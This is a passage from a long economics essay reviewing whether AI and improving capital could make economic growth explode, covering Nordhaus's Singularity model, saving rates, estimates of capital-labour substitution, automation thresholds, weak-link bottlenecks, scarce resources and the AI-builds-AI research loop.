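Nordhaus's mistake seems to come from his use of John Maynard Keynes, who expected capital to become so plentiful that it would earn almost nothing. Nordhaus explains that this forecast fits an economy with σ below one. There, α falls to zero while Y/K settles at a constant, so the gross return falls to zero. With σ equal to one, α and Y/K are both constant in the long run, and so is the return. For the accelerating economy, Nordhaus corrects Keynes on capital's share, which goes to one, but keeps the falling return, which belongs to the case with σ below one.

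He may also have been thinking of what a given amount of computing earns, which does fall. By year 70 in the table, one unit of effective capital earns 98 per cent less than at the start, but the same money buys 1,097 times as many units, so an investor earns far more on each dollar.

The 2015 version goes further and predicts that the return on capital, r, would not exceed the economy's growth rate, g. Thomas Piketty had made r > g famous as a condition for growing inequality. In the long run of Nordhaus's model,

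r − g = (1 − s)cA − h,

which becomes positive and keeps growing as long as people consume some fixed part of output. In the table's economy r is above g from the first year. The 2017 revision leaves this prediction out.

### Whether people would keep saving

Nordhaus assumes a constant saving rate, but the rate might fall in an economy like this. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in twenty years has little reason to save now. If saving fell towards zero as growth rose, scA might never start growing rapidly.

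The first part of the objection is sound. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), who study how advanced AI would affect financial asset prices, find that people save less when they expect very rapid growth. Real interest rates then rise sharply because borrowers compete for less saving. Higher rates increase the reward for saving, and the objection fails if that reward grows fast enough.

Trammell and Korinek show that it does, using the standard rule for how people spread consumption over time:

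growth of consumption = (r − d)/η.

Here r is the return on saving, d is the rate at which people discount the future out of impatience, and η measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to consumption that starts low and rises. If d is 1 per cent and η is 2, people plan for consumption growth of 2 per cent a year when the return is 5 per cent, and 20 per cent a year when it is 41 per cent. As capital improves, r rises without limit, and so does planned consumption growth. Consumption can't outgrow output for ever, so output has to accelerate too, and people have to save enough for that.

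The same rule shows how much people would save. In the long run, consumption grows at about cA/η and output at about scA, because these terms eventually become much larger than the others. The two rates can match only if s is close to 1/η. People therefore end up saving about half of output if η is 2, and about a fifth if η is 5.

Trammell and Korinek allow one exception. If η rose quickly enough as people got richer, saving could fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration, because people would care less and less about having more later. People who can already buy almost anything might feel this way. The rule also assumes that savers look far ahead and receive the return themselves. A tax that took a constant fraction of the return would slow the process but not stop it, because the remainder would still grow without limit.

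Lower saving affects the timing less than one might expect. Halving the saving rate s halves scA, but improvements in capital double it again in about seven years. Lower saving could do more harm early on, before machines can sustain growth by replication.

Saving also depends on who receives the income. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than those who live mainly on capital income, so a shift of income towards capital could raise the saving rate. They also cite less optimistic results from models in which impatient retired people own most of the capital. In the economist Robin Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), better investment opportunities mainly raise the saving rate at first as technology improves. Once demand for capital is high enough, saving hardly responds, and further improvement can raise the return on investment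 instead.

### When the substitution is in what people buy

The substitution described so far is between inputs to production, but consumers can also substitute by spending more on goods that get cheaper. The economist William Baumol described how consumer spending can slow growth, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, so concerts become expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying concerts anyway, a growing share of their spending goes to industries that hardly improve, and overall growth slows. Nordhaus calls the reverse "Baumol's cost euphoria", in which spending moves towards the fast-improving industries and growth rises.

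He works it out for an economy that makes two goods, information and handicrafts, from a single input. Productivity grows at rate h₁ in information and h₂ in handicrafts, and the two goods take fractions θ₁ and θ₂ of consumer spending. With a fixed supply of the input,

growth of consumption = θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂.

Spending on information relative to handicrafts grows at (σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂), where σ now measures how readily consumers replace one good with the other. If σ is 1.25 and productivity rises by 10 per cent a year in information but not at all in handicrafts, the spending ratio grows by 2.5 per cent a year. Nordhaus applies these numbers to computers, which took about 2 per cent of spending in 2000. The predicted share after ten years is about 2.6 per cent, almost exactly the actual share. The shift raises the growth rate of consumption by only 0.06 percentage points over the decade. If the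 spending ratio kept growing by 2.5 per cent a year, information would take about 210 years to reach 80 per cent of spending.

Consumption growth is an average of the growth rates in the two industries, so it can never exceed the faster one, the 10 per cent a year at which information improves. Cheaper information gives consumers more to enjoy, but in this example it doesn't add to the input that makes both goods. Growth in the production version has no such ceiling because output becomes capital, which makes more output. Nordhaus called both cases a Singularity in his 2015 version but reserved the word for the production side in the 2017 revision.

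Nordhaus also tested whether American consumers behave this way by comparing changes in price with changes in share of spending for up to 89 categories since 1929. Over the whole period, categories that became relatively cheaper tended to lose share, which points to the cost disease. The effect was tiny, slowing consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In a set of well-measured industries from the 2015 version, the drag was 0.098 points with petrol and 0.015 without it, so most of it came from a single product that people find hard to give up. The estimate for 1990 to 2013 had the opposite sign, but it was too imprecise to show that consumers' behaviour had changed.

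The test assumes that prices change because of technology, not because of shifts in what people want. This matters for information products. As their prices fell, computers and internet access took a larger share of spending, while cameras and video equipment took a smaller one. Households were buying internet access for the first time during these years, and many would have done so even if its price hadn't fallen.

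## Whether capital can replace labour easily enough

In Nordhaus's model, steady improvement in capital makes growth accelerate only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is above one. Economists have published thousands of estimates of σ, and the more careful ones are mostly below one. However, nearly all of them describe machines that needed people to work with them, so they may be a poor guide to σ for AI.

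### How economists estimate σ

If firms pay each input its marginal product, the CES formula implies that

log(K/L) = constant + σ log(w/r) + (σ − 1) log(A/B).

Here w is the wage and r is the yearly cost of using a unit of capital. A and B are the productivity of capital and labour, as before. Economists estimate σ by comparing how much capital per worker firms use across years, industries or countries with different relative costs.

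The last term makes this comparison unreliable, because nobody can observe A/B directly. Suppose capital per worker grows by 2 per cent a year, and capital's income relative to labour's grows by 1 per cent. If A/B is constant, σ must be 2. But σ could also be 0.5, with labour's productivity growing 3 percentage points a year faster than capital's. Effective capital would then become scarcer relative to effective labour, which would raise capital's share of income. The figures for capital, labour, wages and returns would be the same in both cases. Chirinko (2008), in *σ: The Long and Short of It*, credits Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez with showing in 1978 how hard it is to separate σ from biased technical change, meaning progress that alters A/B.

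Automation also raises capital's share of income, so an economist who doesn't account for it may mistake its effect for a σ above one.

Yearly data tend to bias estimates the other way. A firm can't redesign its factory every time wages change, so these data show less substitution than eventually happens. Chirinko and Mallick (2017), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, filtered out short-lived fluctuations and found that leaving them in makes estimates 40 to 70 per cent too low.

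### Estimates for capital as a whole

Nordhaus ran regressions on data for American non-farm businesses, first assuming that A/B was constant and then letting it follow a steady trend.

| Period | σ with A/B constant | σ with a trend in A/B |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

Whether the full-period estimate of σ is above or below one depends on the assumption about technology. Neither column is clearly right. The first attributes the whole long-run change in capital's share to substitution, including any part that automation caused. The second relies on movements around the trend, which slow adjustment makes smaller. When Nordhaus also corrected for errors that persist from year to year, the full-period estimates became 1.12 and 0.75, neither statistically distinguishable from one.

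Comparing countries removes any bias in technology that all of them share. Investment goods, such as machinery, had become cheaper relative to consumer goods in most countries, but at different rates. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Neiman and Karabarbounis (2014) found that labour's share fell more where these goods became cheaper faster, and from this they estimated σ at about 1.25. At that value, if labour earns 60 per cent of income, an extra 10 per cent fall in the price of investment goods lowers labour's share by about one percentage point. They concluded that cheaper investment goods explained roughly half of the fall in labour's share.

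Neiman and Karabarbounis's comparison of countries is the best-known evidence for a σ above one, but the result depends on how the cost of using capital is measured. They treated each country's trend as a move between two steady states, which implies that the cost of using capital fell in proportion to the price of buying it. Glover and Short (2019) used the same data but allowed for economies that were still adjusting, and estimated σ near or below one. The comparison also can't rule out that countries with fast-falling equipment prices automated faster for other reasons.

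Nordhaus also cites the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who combined estimates from individual factories into a σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing. The combined figure has to include substitution between factories as well as within them, because when machines get cheaper, factories that use many of them can cut prices and win customers from factories that use more labour. The method needs no assumption about how technology changed over time, so it avoids the main weakness of Nordhaus's regressions, but it covers only manufacturing.

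Surveys of the literature favour low values for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Chirinko put the weight of the evidence between 0.4 and 0.6. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but they found strong signs of publication bias. Imprecise estimates can be far too high or far too low. If researchers discard the low ones, the imprecise estimates that get published will be higher on average than the precise ones, and Gechert and colleagues found this pattern. Correcting for the bias lowered the average to 0.5.

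They then gave more weight to studies that compare industries instead of countries and that use data on the cost of capital as well as wages. This lowered the estimate to 0.3, with a 95 per cent interval reaching 0.6. They acknowledge that choosing the best method is subjective. Slow adjustment may also have pulled some of the underlying estimates down. But even if 0.3 were 40 to 70 per cent below the true value, the true value would be between 0.5 and 1.

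*The Factor Bias of External Inputs* (Ruzic, 2026) helps explain why studies that rely on wages report higher values. When wages rise, a firm can employ fewer people by buying parts and services from outside suppliers, including foreign ones. Its capital per worker then rises even if it uses no more machines, and this looks like automation. Ruzic used American data for 1963 to 2016 and an analysis of earlier estimates, and found that capital per worker responds 40 to 80 per cent more strongly to the price of labour than to the price of capital. Some of the high estimates may therefore measure outsourcing.

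New estimates for capital as a whole remain below one. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) put σ at 0.92 for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and at 0.72 for eleven other rich countries together. The margin of error is narrow for the American estimate, but for the other estimate it is wide enough to include one. Autor and Kausik used an approximation that works best when σ is near one, and their result depends on the units in which they measure capital. Measuring each input relative to its value in a base period avoids this dependence on units. Gechert and colleagues found that studies that do so report values about 0.3 lower on average.

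### Computers, software and AI

Nordhaus's model is about information capital, for which σ could differ from its value for buildings and lorries. He estimated σ from changes in the price of each type of capital and in its share of the total capital stock. For 1929 to 2015, his estimates were 1.57 for information-processing equipment and 3.46 for intellectual property, which includes software and research. For 2000 to 2015, they were only 0.60 for both computers and communications equipment, while software stayed above one at 1.25.

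These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Nordhaus compares each type of capital with the rest of the capital stock, so he measures how readily firms switch between kinds of capital, and only indirectly how readily they replace workers. His method also attributes to falling prices any growth in a product's share that came from new uses. It fails when prices hardly move, giving an estimate of 387 for research and development from 1989 to 2000.

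Jerbashian (2024), in *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, included labour directly. Using data for nine European countries from 1996 to 2020, he estimated σ at 1.19 between labour and combined information technology and intellectual property capital, and at 0.75 between labour and other capital. The version published in 2026 reaches the same conclusion about which kind of capital substitutes for labour. This fits Nordhaus's mechanism well, since the capital that improves fastest also replaces labour most easily.

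The same model's estimates of technical progress are hard to believe, though. They imply that information technology doubled in productivity every year, while intellectual property lost about a tenth of its productivity. Since σ and biased technical change are hard to separate, these implausible estimates also cast doubt on the estimates of σ. The estimate of σ for capital as a whole also depends on the model. Jerbashian's separate estimates for different types of capital imply a σ of about 1.37 for all capital in 1996, but treating capital as a single input gives a value below one.

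Hardware and software may differ in how easily they replace labour. Jerbashian cites a study of South Korean firms by Aum and Shin, who found that information equipment complements labour while software replaces it. Nordhaus's figures for 2000 to 2015 show a similar split. Luduvice and Pinheiro used hardware data, on computers and peripherals, to stand in for AI capital. They estimated σ at 0.89 between AI capital and a bundle of skilled workers and ordinary equipment, and it stayed below one every time they re-estimated it on resampled data. Because of the data they used, their estimate mostly reflects how offices and factories have used computers and is less informative about language models.

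The most direct evidence on advanced AI comes from the companies that build it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and researchers from 27 yearly observations on four firms. σ is 2.58 when the input is total research computing, but about −0.10 when the input is the number of experiments that firms can run at the scale of leading models. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so the second result effectively means zero, with researchers and experiments used in fixed proportions. The sample is too small to show which version is right.

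### Whether AI would change σ

The value of σ depends on the production methods available to firms, and a new kind of machine can change them. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) contrasts self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, with autopilots, which work alongside pilots. Data from an economy full of autopilots would show a low σ, but would not show what airlines would do with an aircraft that needed no pilot. In Nordhaus's example, cutting a crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite.

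Trammell and Korinek accept that σ is at most one today. They define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own, so their account starts from the low σ of the past. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) likewise notes that existing estimates concern traditional capital. Economists have also begun to drop the assumption that σ is fixed. Feder and Antonelli (2026), for example, use a production function in which it can change over time.

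Without good data on AI, modellers choose very different values for the elasticity of substitution, σ. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses a central value of about 0.61, based on economy-wide estimates of 0.45 to 0.87. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) sets σ between AI and labour at 2. Each model's forecasts depend partly on the value chosen.

AI could raise σ, but it may not have done so yet and may not do so soon. Even a machine that can do a whole job will replace workers only if its cost is competitive. If a cleaning robot costs ten times as much as a cleaner, firms will keep hiring cleaners, and past estimates of σ will still describe their behaviour well.

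Replacing the last part of a job can be especially expensive. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a small AI system could replace 80.4 per cent of the labour in a simple task with two possible answers. A medium-sized system could replace 91.1 per cent, removing only about half of the work the small system left. A firm might reasonably stop there and keep some workers, and labour would then still limit output.

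### When rising wages make the machine worth building

A machine that is too expensive today may become competitive without getting any cheaper, because wages rise. Trammell and Korinek trace the general idea that high wages encourage automation to a 1962 work by Habakkuk. They credit Robin Hanson in 2001 and Sasaki in 2023 with applying it to machines that can do all work. Their own version is

Y = T(zK)^α [L + θ(1 − z)K]^(1−α).

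Here T is general technology, and α is capital's share of income while people still do all the work. Firms use a fraction z of their capital as ordinary equipment, such as buildings and tools, and the rest as machines that can do anything a worker can. One unit of capital in this form does the work of θ people, so replacing one person takes 1/θ units of capital.

At first firms use only equipment. Another unit of it adds αY/K to output. The same unit of capital, used as worker-replacing machines, would add θ(1 − α)Y/L. Building the machines becomes worthwhile once

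K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α).

Capital per worker matters because, when it is high, wages are high compared with the return investors could earn on ordinary equipment.

For example, suppose each worker produces 100,000 dollars of output a year with 300,000 dollars of capital, and α is one third. The wage is then about 67,000 dollars, and capital earns a gross return of 11 per cent. A machine that costs 2 million dollars and replaces one worker would have to earn 222,000 dollars a year to match that return, but it would save only the worker's wage, so nobody would build it. At this α, the machine becomes worth building when capital per worker reaches half the machine's cost, or 1 million dollars. If capital per worker and wages both grow by 2 per cent a year, that takes 61 years.

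| Cost of a machine that replaces one worker | Capital per worker needed | Years until worth building, cost fixed | Years if the cost falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $300,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $1 million | $500,000 | 26 | 4 |
| $2 million | $1 million | 61 | 10 |
| $10 million | $5 million | 142 | 22 |

The third column supports Trammell and Korinek's claim that full automation will eventually pay even if the machines never get cheaper. The last column shows why those who expect automation soon are relying on falling costs. The gap closes much faster when machine costs fall by 10 per cent a year than when wages rise by 2 per cent a year.

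The model also shows how past estimates could mislead. Before the threshold, production is Cobb-Douglas and σ is exactly one, however many years of data an economist collects. After it, firms can always add either workers or machines that do the same work, so output becomes

Y = constant × T(θ^(1−α)K + θ^(−α)L).

In this formula capital and labour are perfect substitutes, so σ is infinite. The earlier data on capital, wages and output would not have signalled the change. Comparing the machine's cost with the wage would give a better warning, and firms could do this before anyone bought a machine.

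Crossing the threshold doesn't immediately produce fast growth, because the machines must also become productive enough to replace themselves without people's help. With saving at 21 per cent of output and depreciation at 5 per cent a year, as in the earlier examples, this would take another 58 years if general technology kept improving at the same pace and the cost of machines stayed fixed. If the cost also kept falling by 10 per cent a year, it would take about 9 years.

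The argument assumes that wages keep rising and that firms can build a machine for every kind of work at a fixed cost, measured in output. If the machines needed a scarce mineral, for example, its price could rise as firms built more of them. Machine costs could then rise along with wages, and the threshold would move further away as capital per worker grew.

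## How unautomated tasks and scarce inputs limit growth

Many economists doubt that firms can build a machine for every kind of work or avoid running short of materials, both of which the case for full automation assumes. They accept that computers will keep improving, but argue that total output is limited by essential tasks and inputs that are hard to improve. For example, a hospital that can read a scan in seconds can treat few extra patients without more nurses or beds.

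The best-known version of this argument is Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts toward industries that hardly improve. Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tasks within production and use it to explain how automation could continue for two centuries without speeding up growth.

### When automation raises the growth rate

Aghion and colleagues start from a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998, in which automation does speed up growth. Output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of n tasks:

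Y = T × X₁^α₁ × X₂^α₂ × … × Xₙ^αₙ.

T is general technology, each X is the amount of one task that gets done, and the exponents add up to one. A unit of any task takes one worker before automation and one unit of capital afterwards. If firms assign capital and labour in the best way, the formula reduces, apart from a constant, to

Y = T K^α L^(1−α).

Here α is the sum of the exponents on the automated tasks, and it is also capital's share of income. If T grows at rate g and people save a constant fraction of output, then in the long run

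growth of output per worker = g/(1 − α).

Output per worker grows at the rate of technology growth divided by 1 − α, where α is the share of tasks automated. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for the extra capital that people build out of extra output. If technology grows by 1.34 per cent a year, output per worker grows by 2 per cent a year when a third of tasks are automated, 2.7 per cent when half are, and 13.4 per cent when nine tenths are.

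Both growth and capital's share should therefore have risen steadily since the Industrial Revolution. But both have been roughly constant over the long run (the Kaldor facts), so Aghion and colleagues change how tasks combine in their model.

### When automation only keeps growth going

In their version, tasks are gross complements. Here σ describes how well one task replaces another. Suppose σ is 0.5, machines do a fraction m of the tasks, and a unit of capital or labour produces one unit of any task assigned to it. Then

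1/Y = m²/K + (1 − m)²/L.

This is the formula from the discussion of Jones and Liu, except that machines never get better at a task, so all growth comes from automating more tasks. Suppose machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and saving keeps capital worth three years of output.

| Year | Tasks done by machines | Capital share | Growth of output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
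| 0 | 50% | 8% | 1.8% |
| 161 | 90% | 27% | 1.9% |
| 391 | 99% | 33% | 2.0% |

Growth hardly changes over four centuries of automation. Each year the same workforce is spread over 1 per cent fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labour and fewer tasks hold output back. Together these effects raise output by about 2 per cent a year. For other values of σ, the long-run growth rate is the yearly rate of automation divided by 1 − σ.

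Capital's share of income levels off at a third, although machines end up doing nearly all the tasks. In the last row, people do 1 per cent of the tasks but earn two thirds of all income, because production requires those tasks and they become more expensive as everything else becomes plentiful.

The balance depends on automation slowing down. The share of all tasks newly automated each year falls from half a percentage point in the first year to a hundredth of a point by year 391. If engineers kept automating half a point a year, no human tasks would remain after a century. With a tenth of tasks still left to people, growth would already be close to 10 per cent a year, provided that saving kept up.

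Other models with complementary tasks do not produce this balance. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as they accumulate data. Firms put extra capital into the tasks where machines have little data, so machines improve at the next task to be automated about as fast as at the ones they already do. Automation then spreads quickly enough to outweigh the Baumol effect, and capital's share rises. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model, in which growth can reach a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

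### The ceiling on output

A simpler example has only two tasks, designing buildings and constructing them. They matter equally, and σ is again 0.5:

1/Y = 0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂.

Design (X₁) improves while construction (X₂) stays at 1.

| Improvement in design | Output | Design's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 9% |
| 1,000-fold | 1.998 | 0.1% |
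| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% |

The first tenfold improvement yields more than four fifths of the possible gain. The next hundredfold improvement raises output by only a tenth, because the economy already has more designs than it can build.

If machines also take over construction and become a thousand times as productive there, output jumps from about 2 to 1,000. Automating the last task has a far larger effect than automating any earlier one because every further improvement in the machines then raises output proportionally.

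Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the general formula for the ceiling:

highest output ÷ initial output = [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Here s is the initial share of income that the improving tasks earn. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output by 0.9 per cent if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that cognitive work now earns half of labour's income, or a third of all income, and that AI does all of this work without limit. With σ at 0.3, output rises by only about 19 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, cites this figure to support its forecast.

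The 19 per cent gain assumes that all other inputs stay fixed and that the office workers whom AI replaces do no other work. If they moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be 48 per cent under the same assumptions about σ and income shares. Once saving had restored the old ratio of capital to output, output would be 2.7 times its original level. Spread over 30 years, this one-off gain would add more than 3 percentage points to annual growth. Both larger gains depend on people such as former accountants becoming competent nurses and electricians. The original estimate is small as much because it holds other inputs fixed as because of the bottleneck.

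### Weak links in the American economy

Economists call tasks that hold back output "weak links." Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much weak links have mattered. In their model, firms use whichever of capital or labour is cheaper for each task, but one task is a poor substitute for another. They set σ between tasks at 0.3. Many estimates of σ between capital and labour are higher because they also include the substitution that occurs when firms automate more tasks.

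They also point to computers' share of income in the American private business sector, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though the quantity of computing has grown enormously. An elasticity of substitution (σ) below one would produce this fall.

Their accounting concerns total factor productivity, the part of output that larger quantities of capital and labour don't explain:

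productivity growth = baseline + capital's share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement).

Improvement here means the yearly rise in what a machine or a person can produce at a given task. The baseline covers people's own improvement and all remaining sources of progress. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%.

Almost all productivity growth therefore came from machines improving faster than people. This was possible only because machines kept taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated nothing further after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at their old tasks, and capital's share would have dropped almost to zero.

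The weakest part of the study is its measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of private business tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If automation spread at half the estimated pace, the yearly advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the main result for private business largely disappears.

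They then simulate the future with a model in which machines can also take over research. In one calibration, machines across the economy keep improving at the rate they have in private business. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other calibration, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030, approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

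The faster calibration starts from growth of 4.2 per cent a year, twice the American average, so its dates are probably too early even if its assumption about machines is right. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk include a revised version that starts at 4.7 per cent.

The long-run outcome in each calibration depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may resist automation for decades include calming a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. If machines can never do some of these, growth eventually drops to about 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at them. If machines can do all of them, growth explodes. In a middle case, the fraction of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share then stays near 36 per cent, and in the slower calibration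 growth rises slowly towards 19 per cent a year.

In the slower calibration, the three paths look the same for about 75 years, so steady growth in the coming decades would provide very little evidence about whether some tasks can never be automated.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to these bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply on the investor blog Bayesian Investor, argues that past machines did one job each, so the remaining jobs were automated slowly, one after another. Systems that learn many kinds of work could take over the remaining jobs together. The post predicts that robots will match people at general physical labour around 2030. After that, human labour would no longer limit growth, even with a low σ, and the important weak links would be inputs such as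 energy.

This reply is logically sound, since the ceiling in the two-task example disappears once machines can do both tasks. The prediction about robots is less certain, because it assumes that the rapid progress on cognitive tests will extend to physical work and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering.

### Bottlenecks in software development

Software offers a direct test, because AI has advanced furthest there and developers record each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. Some tools completed lines of code as the developer typed, others wrote code alongside the developer, and the most advanced carried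 out whole assignments alone.

| Stage of production | Increase after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 30% |

The number of lines of code rose about seventeenfold. People still had to review the changes, combine them and decide what to release, and these stages sped up much less. Demirer and colleagues fit a model of the whole process to these results and estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between the work that AI speeds up and the human effort that follows it. This is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

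The gains shrink further when measured by how much people use the software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, though hardly at all in one. Total use of new apps in the three months after release has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

Human bottlenecks may not explain all of the drop in gains from code to releases. Line counts overstate the initial gain if AI writes longer code than a person would for the same function, and commit counts overstate it if AI encourages developers to record their changes more often. The study also has little information about quality and doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use. Demirer and colleagues caution that the figures may not apply to other industries.

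The bottleneck can also change as tools improve. Tools that only complete lines of code raised software releases by about 10 per cent, and adding the two newer kinds brought the increase to 30 per cent. The newer tools also help with later stages of the process, and the gain would grow again if AI could review its own code reliably.

### Land, energy and materials

Even an economy with no human tasks left would need land, energy and raw materials. Trammell and Korinek add an input in fixed supply, which they call land for short, to the production function:

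Y = T × F(K, L)^ᾱ × W^(1−ᾱ).

W is the amount of land, and ᾱ is the share of income earned by capital and labour together. Once machines can replace people, F grows with the capital stock, and only land stays scarce. If general technology grows at rate g, long-run growth is

growth of Y = g/(1 − ᾱ).

This is the equation from Zeira's model again, with land replacing labour as the input that people cannot build. Technology growth of 1.34 per cent gives output growth of 2 per cent when inputs that people can build earn a third of income, and about 27 per cent when they earn 95 per cent. In the 95 per cent case, an extra 1 per cent of output allows 1 per cent more machines, which add another 0.95 per cent to output, and so on. The total effect is 20 times the original improvement, compared with 1.5 times when capital earns a third of income.

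The formula gives the economy's eventual growth rate but not the time needed to reach it, which can be very long. If people save 21 per cent of output, 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and capital is still worth three years of output when machines take over the last human tasks, growth starts at only 3.2 per cent a year. It takes about 65 years to reach 10 per cent and nearly 160 to reach 20 per cent. If the machines were initially four times as productive, growth would start at 23 per cent. Growth over the next few generations therefore depends more on how good machines are when they replace people than on the exact share of land.

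In Nordhaus's model, capital that improves by 10 per cent a year makes the growth rate rise forever if no input is fixed. If land earns 5 per cent of income in this Cobb-Douglas form, the growth rate instead levels off at 190 per cent a year. Trammell and Korinek reasonably call the land constraint a technicality when land's share is this small.

The limit is much tighter if the fixed input is a gross complement to everything else, because growth then stops. Jones and Tonetti's ceiling formula applies here too. If land earns 5 per cent of income, unlimited machines can raise output at most 20-fold when σ is 0.5 and 3.6-fold when σ is 0.3. Land's share of income would rise as output approached the limit, and with σ at 0.5 it would reach half by the time output had grown tenfold.

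Trammell and Korinek think scarce natural resources are unlikely to limit growth in the foreseeable future. Natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income, and this share is not noticeably rising. People use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight. Rare-earth metals, which are used in much electronic equipment, are widespread in the Earth's crust at low concentrations, so people could extract more of them with enough energy.

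These facts are more reassuring about ordinary growth than about explosive growth. If energy use rose in step with output, a 5,000-fold margin would last about 430 years at 2 per cent growth but only 47 years at 20 per cent. The small income share shows that the supply and efficient use of resources have kept up with growth of a few per cent a year, but it is weak evidence about how they would respond to growth ten times as fast or in an economy many times larger.

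Shortages can also arise long before resources run out. A company can install servers in months, but a large power station or transmission line takes years to plan and build. Data centres may therefore have to wait for electricity even when the world has plenty of untapped energy. Such delays slow the build-up of capital but do not permanently cap output.

### How bottlenecks can ease

People can get more output from a fixed supply of land or energy by using it more efficiently. Better crops raise the yield of a field, and more efficient chips do more calculations with the same electricity. If each unit of a scarce resource supports 2 per cent more output every year, the ceiling on output also rises by 2 per cent a year. But where the resource is a gross complement, growth of 20 per cent a year can last only if the resource's efficiency or supply eventually grows at that pace, so rapid progress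 in chips alone would not be enough.

Bottlenecks also attract money because weak links are scarce and, as Jones points out, whoever supplies them earns high returns. Firms may be able to remove some of the present bottlenecks in AI by spending. Bontadini and colleagues find a pattern in the data on AI capital that fits both weak links and a lack of investment in organisational capital, such as redesigned procedures and new ways of dividing up work. Firms need such changes before AI can be fully productive, and making them takes time, so on this reading AI's effect has been small so far partly because it is delayed.

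High returns to removing a bottleneck don't guarantee that money can remove it, because someone also has to invent a substitute that customers accept. Baumol's string quartet, for example, still needs four players, however expensive concerts become.

A ceiling may also be so high that the economy could grow explosively for years before reaching it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines did 81 per cent of tasks in 2023 and labour earned 58 per cent of income. If machines could do 95 per cent of tasks in unlimited quantities, and everyone worked on the other 5 per cent, output per person would be about 8.5 times its 2023 level with σ at 0.3. An economy growing by 20 per cent a year, Nordhaus's threshold for the Singularity, would take almost 12 years to reach that level. If people kept only 1 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling would be 85 times the 2023 level, and reaching it at the same rate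 would take 24 years. Growth that fast would still require machines to take over the tasks within a decade or two. In Jones and Tonetti's data, machines took more than 70 years to go from a third of tasks to four fifths.

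## What happens when output also improves the capital

Machines could take over tasks much faster if they also did the research that improves machines. Nordhaus's model leaves this out because its capital improves by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of output. Real firms fund research into better machines out of revenue, so the rate of improvement depends on how much the economy produces and how much research its machines can do.

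### The technological loop and the economic loop

AI systems already help to write the code and run the experiments behind new AI systems. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a Georgetown University workshop report (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), they are increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies. If the new systems are better at this work, the next ones arrive sooner. This is the technological loop. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described its extreme form, an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine cleverer than any person designs still better machines.

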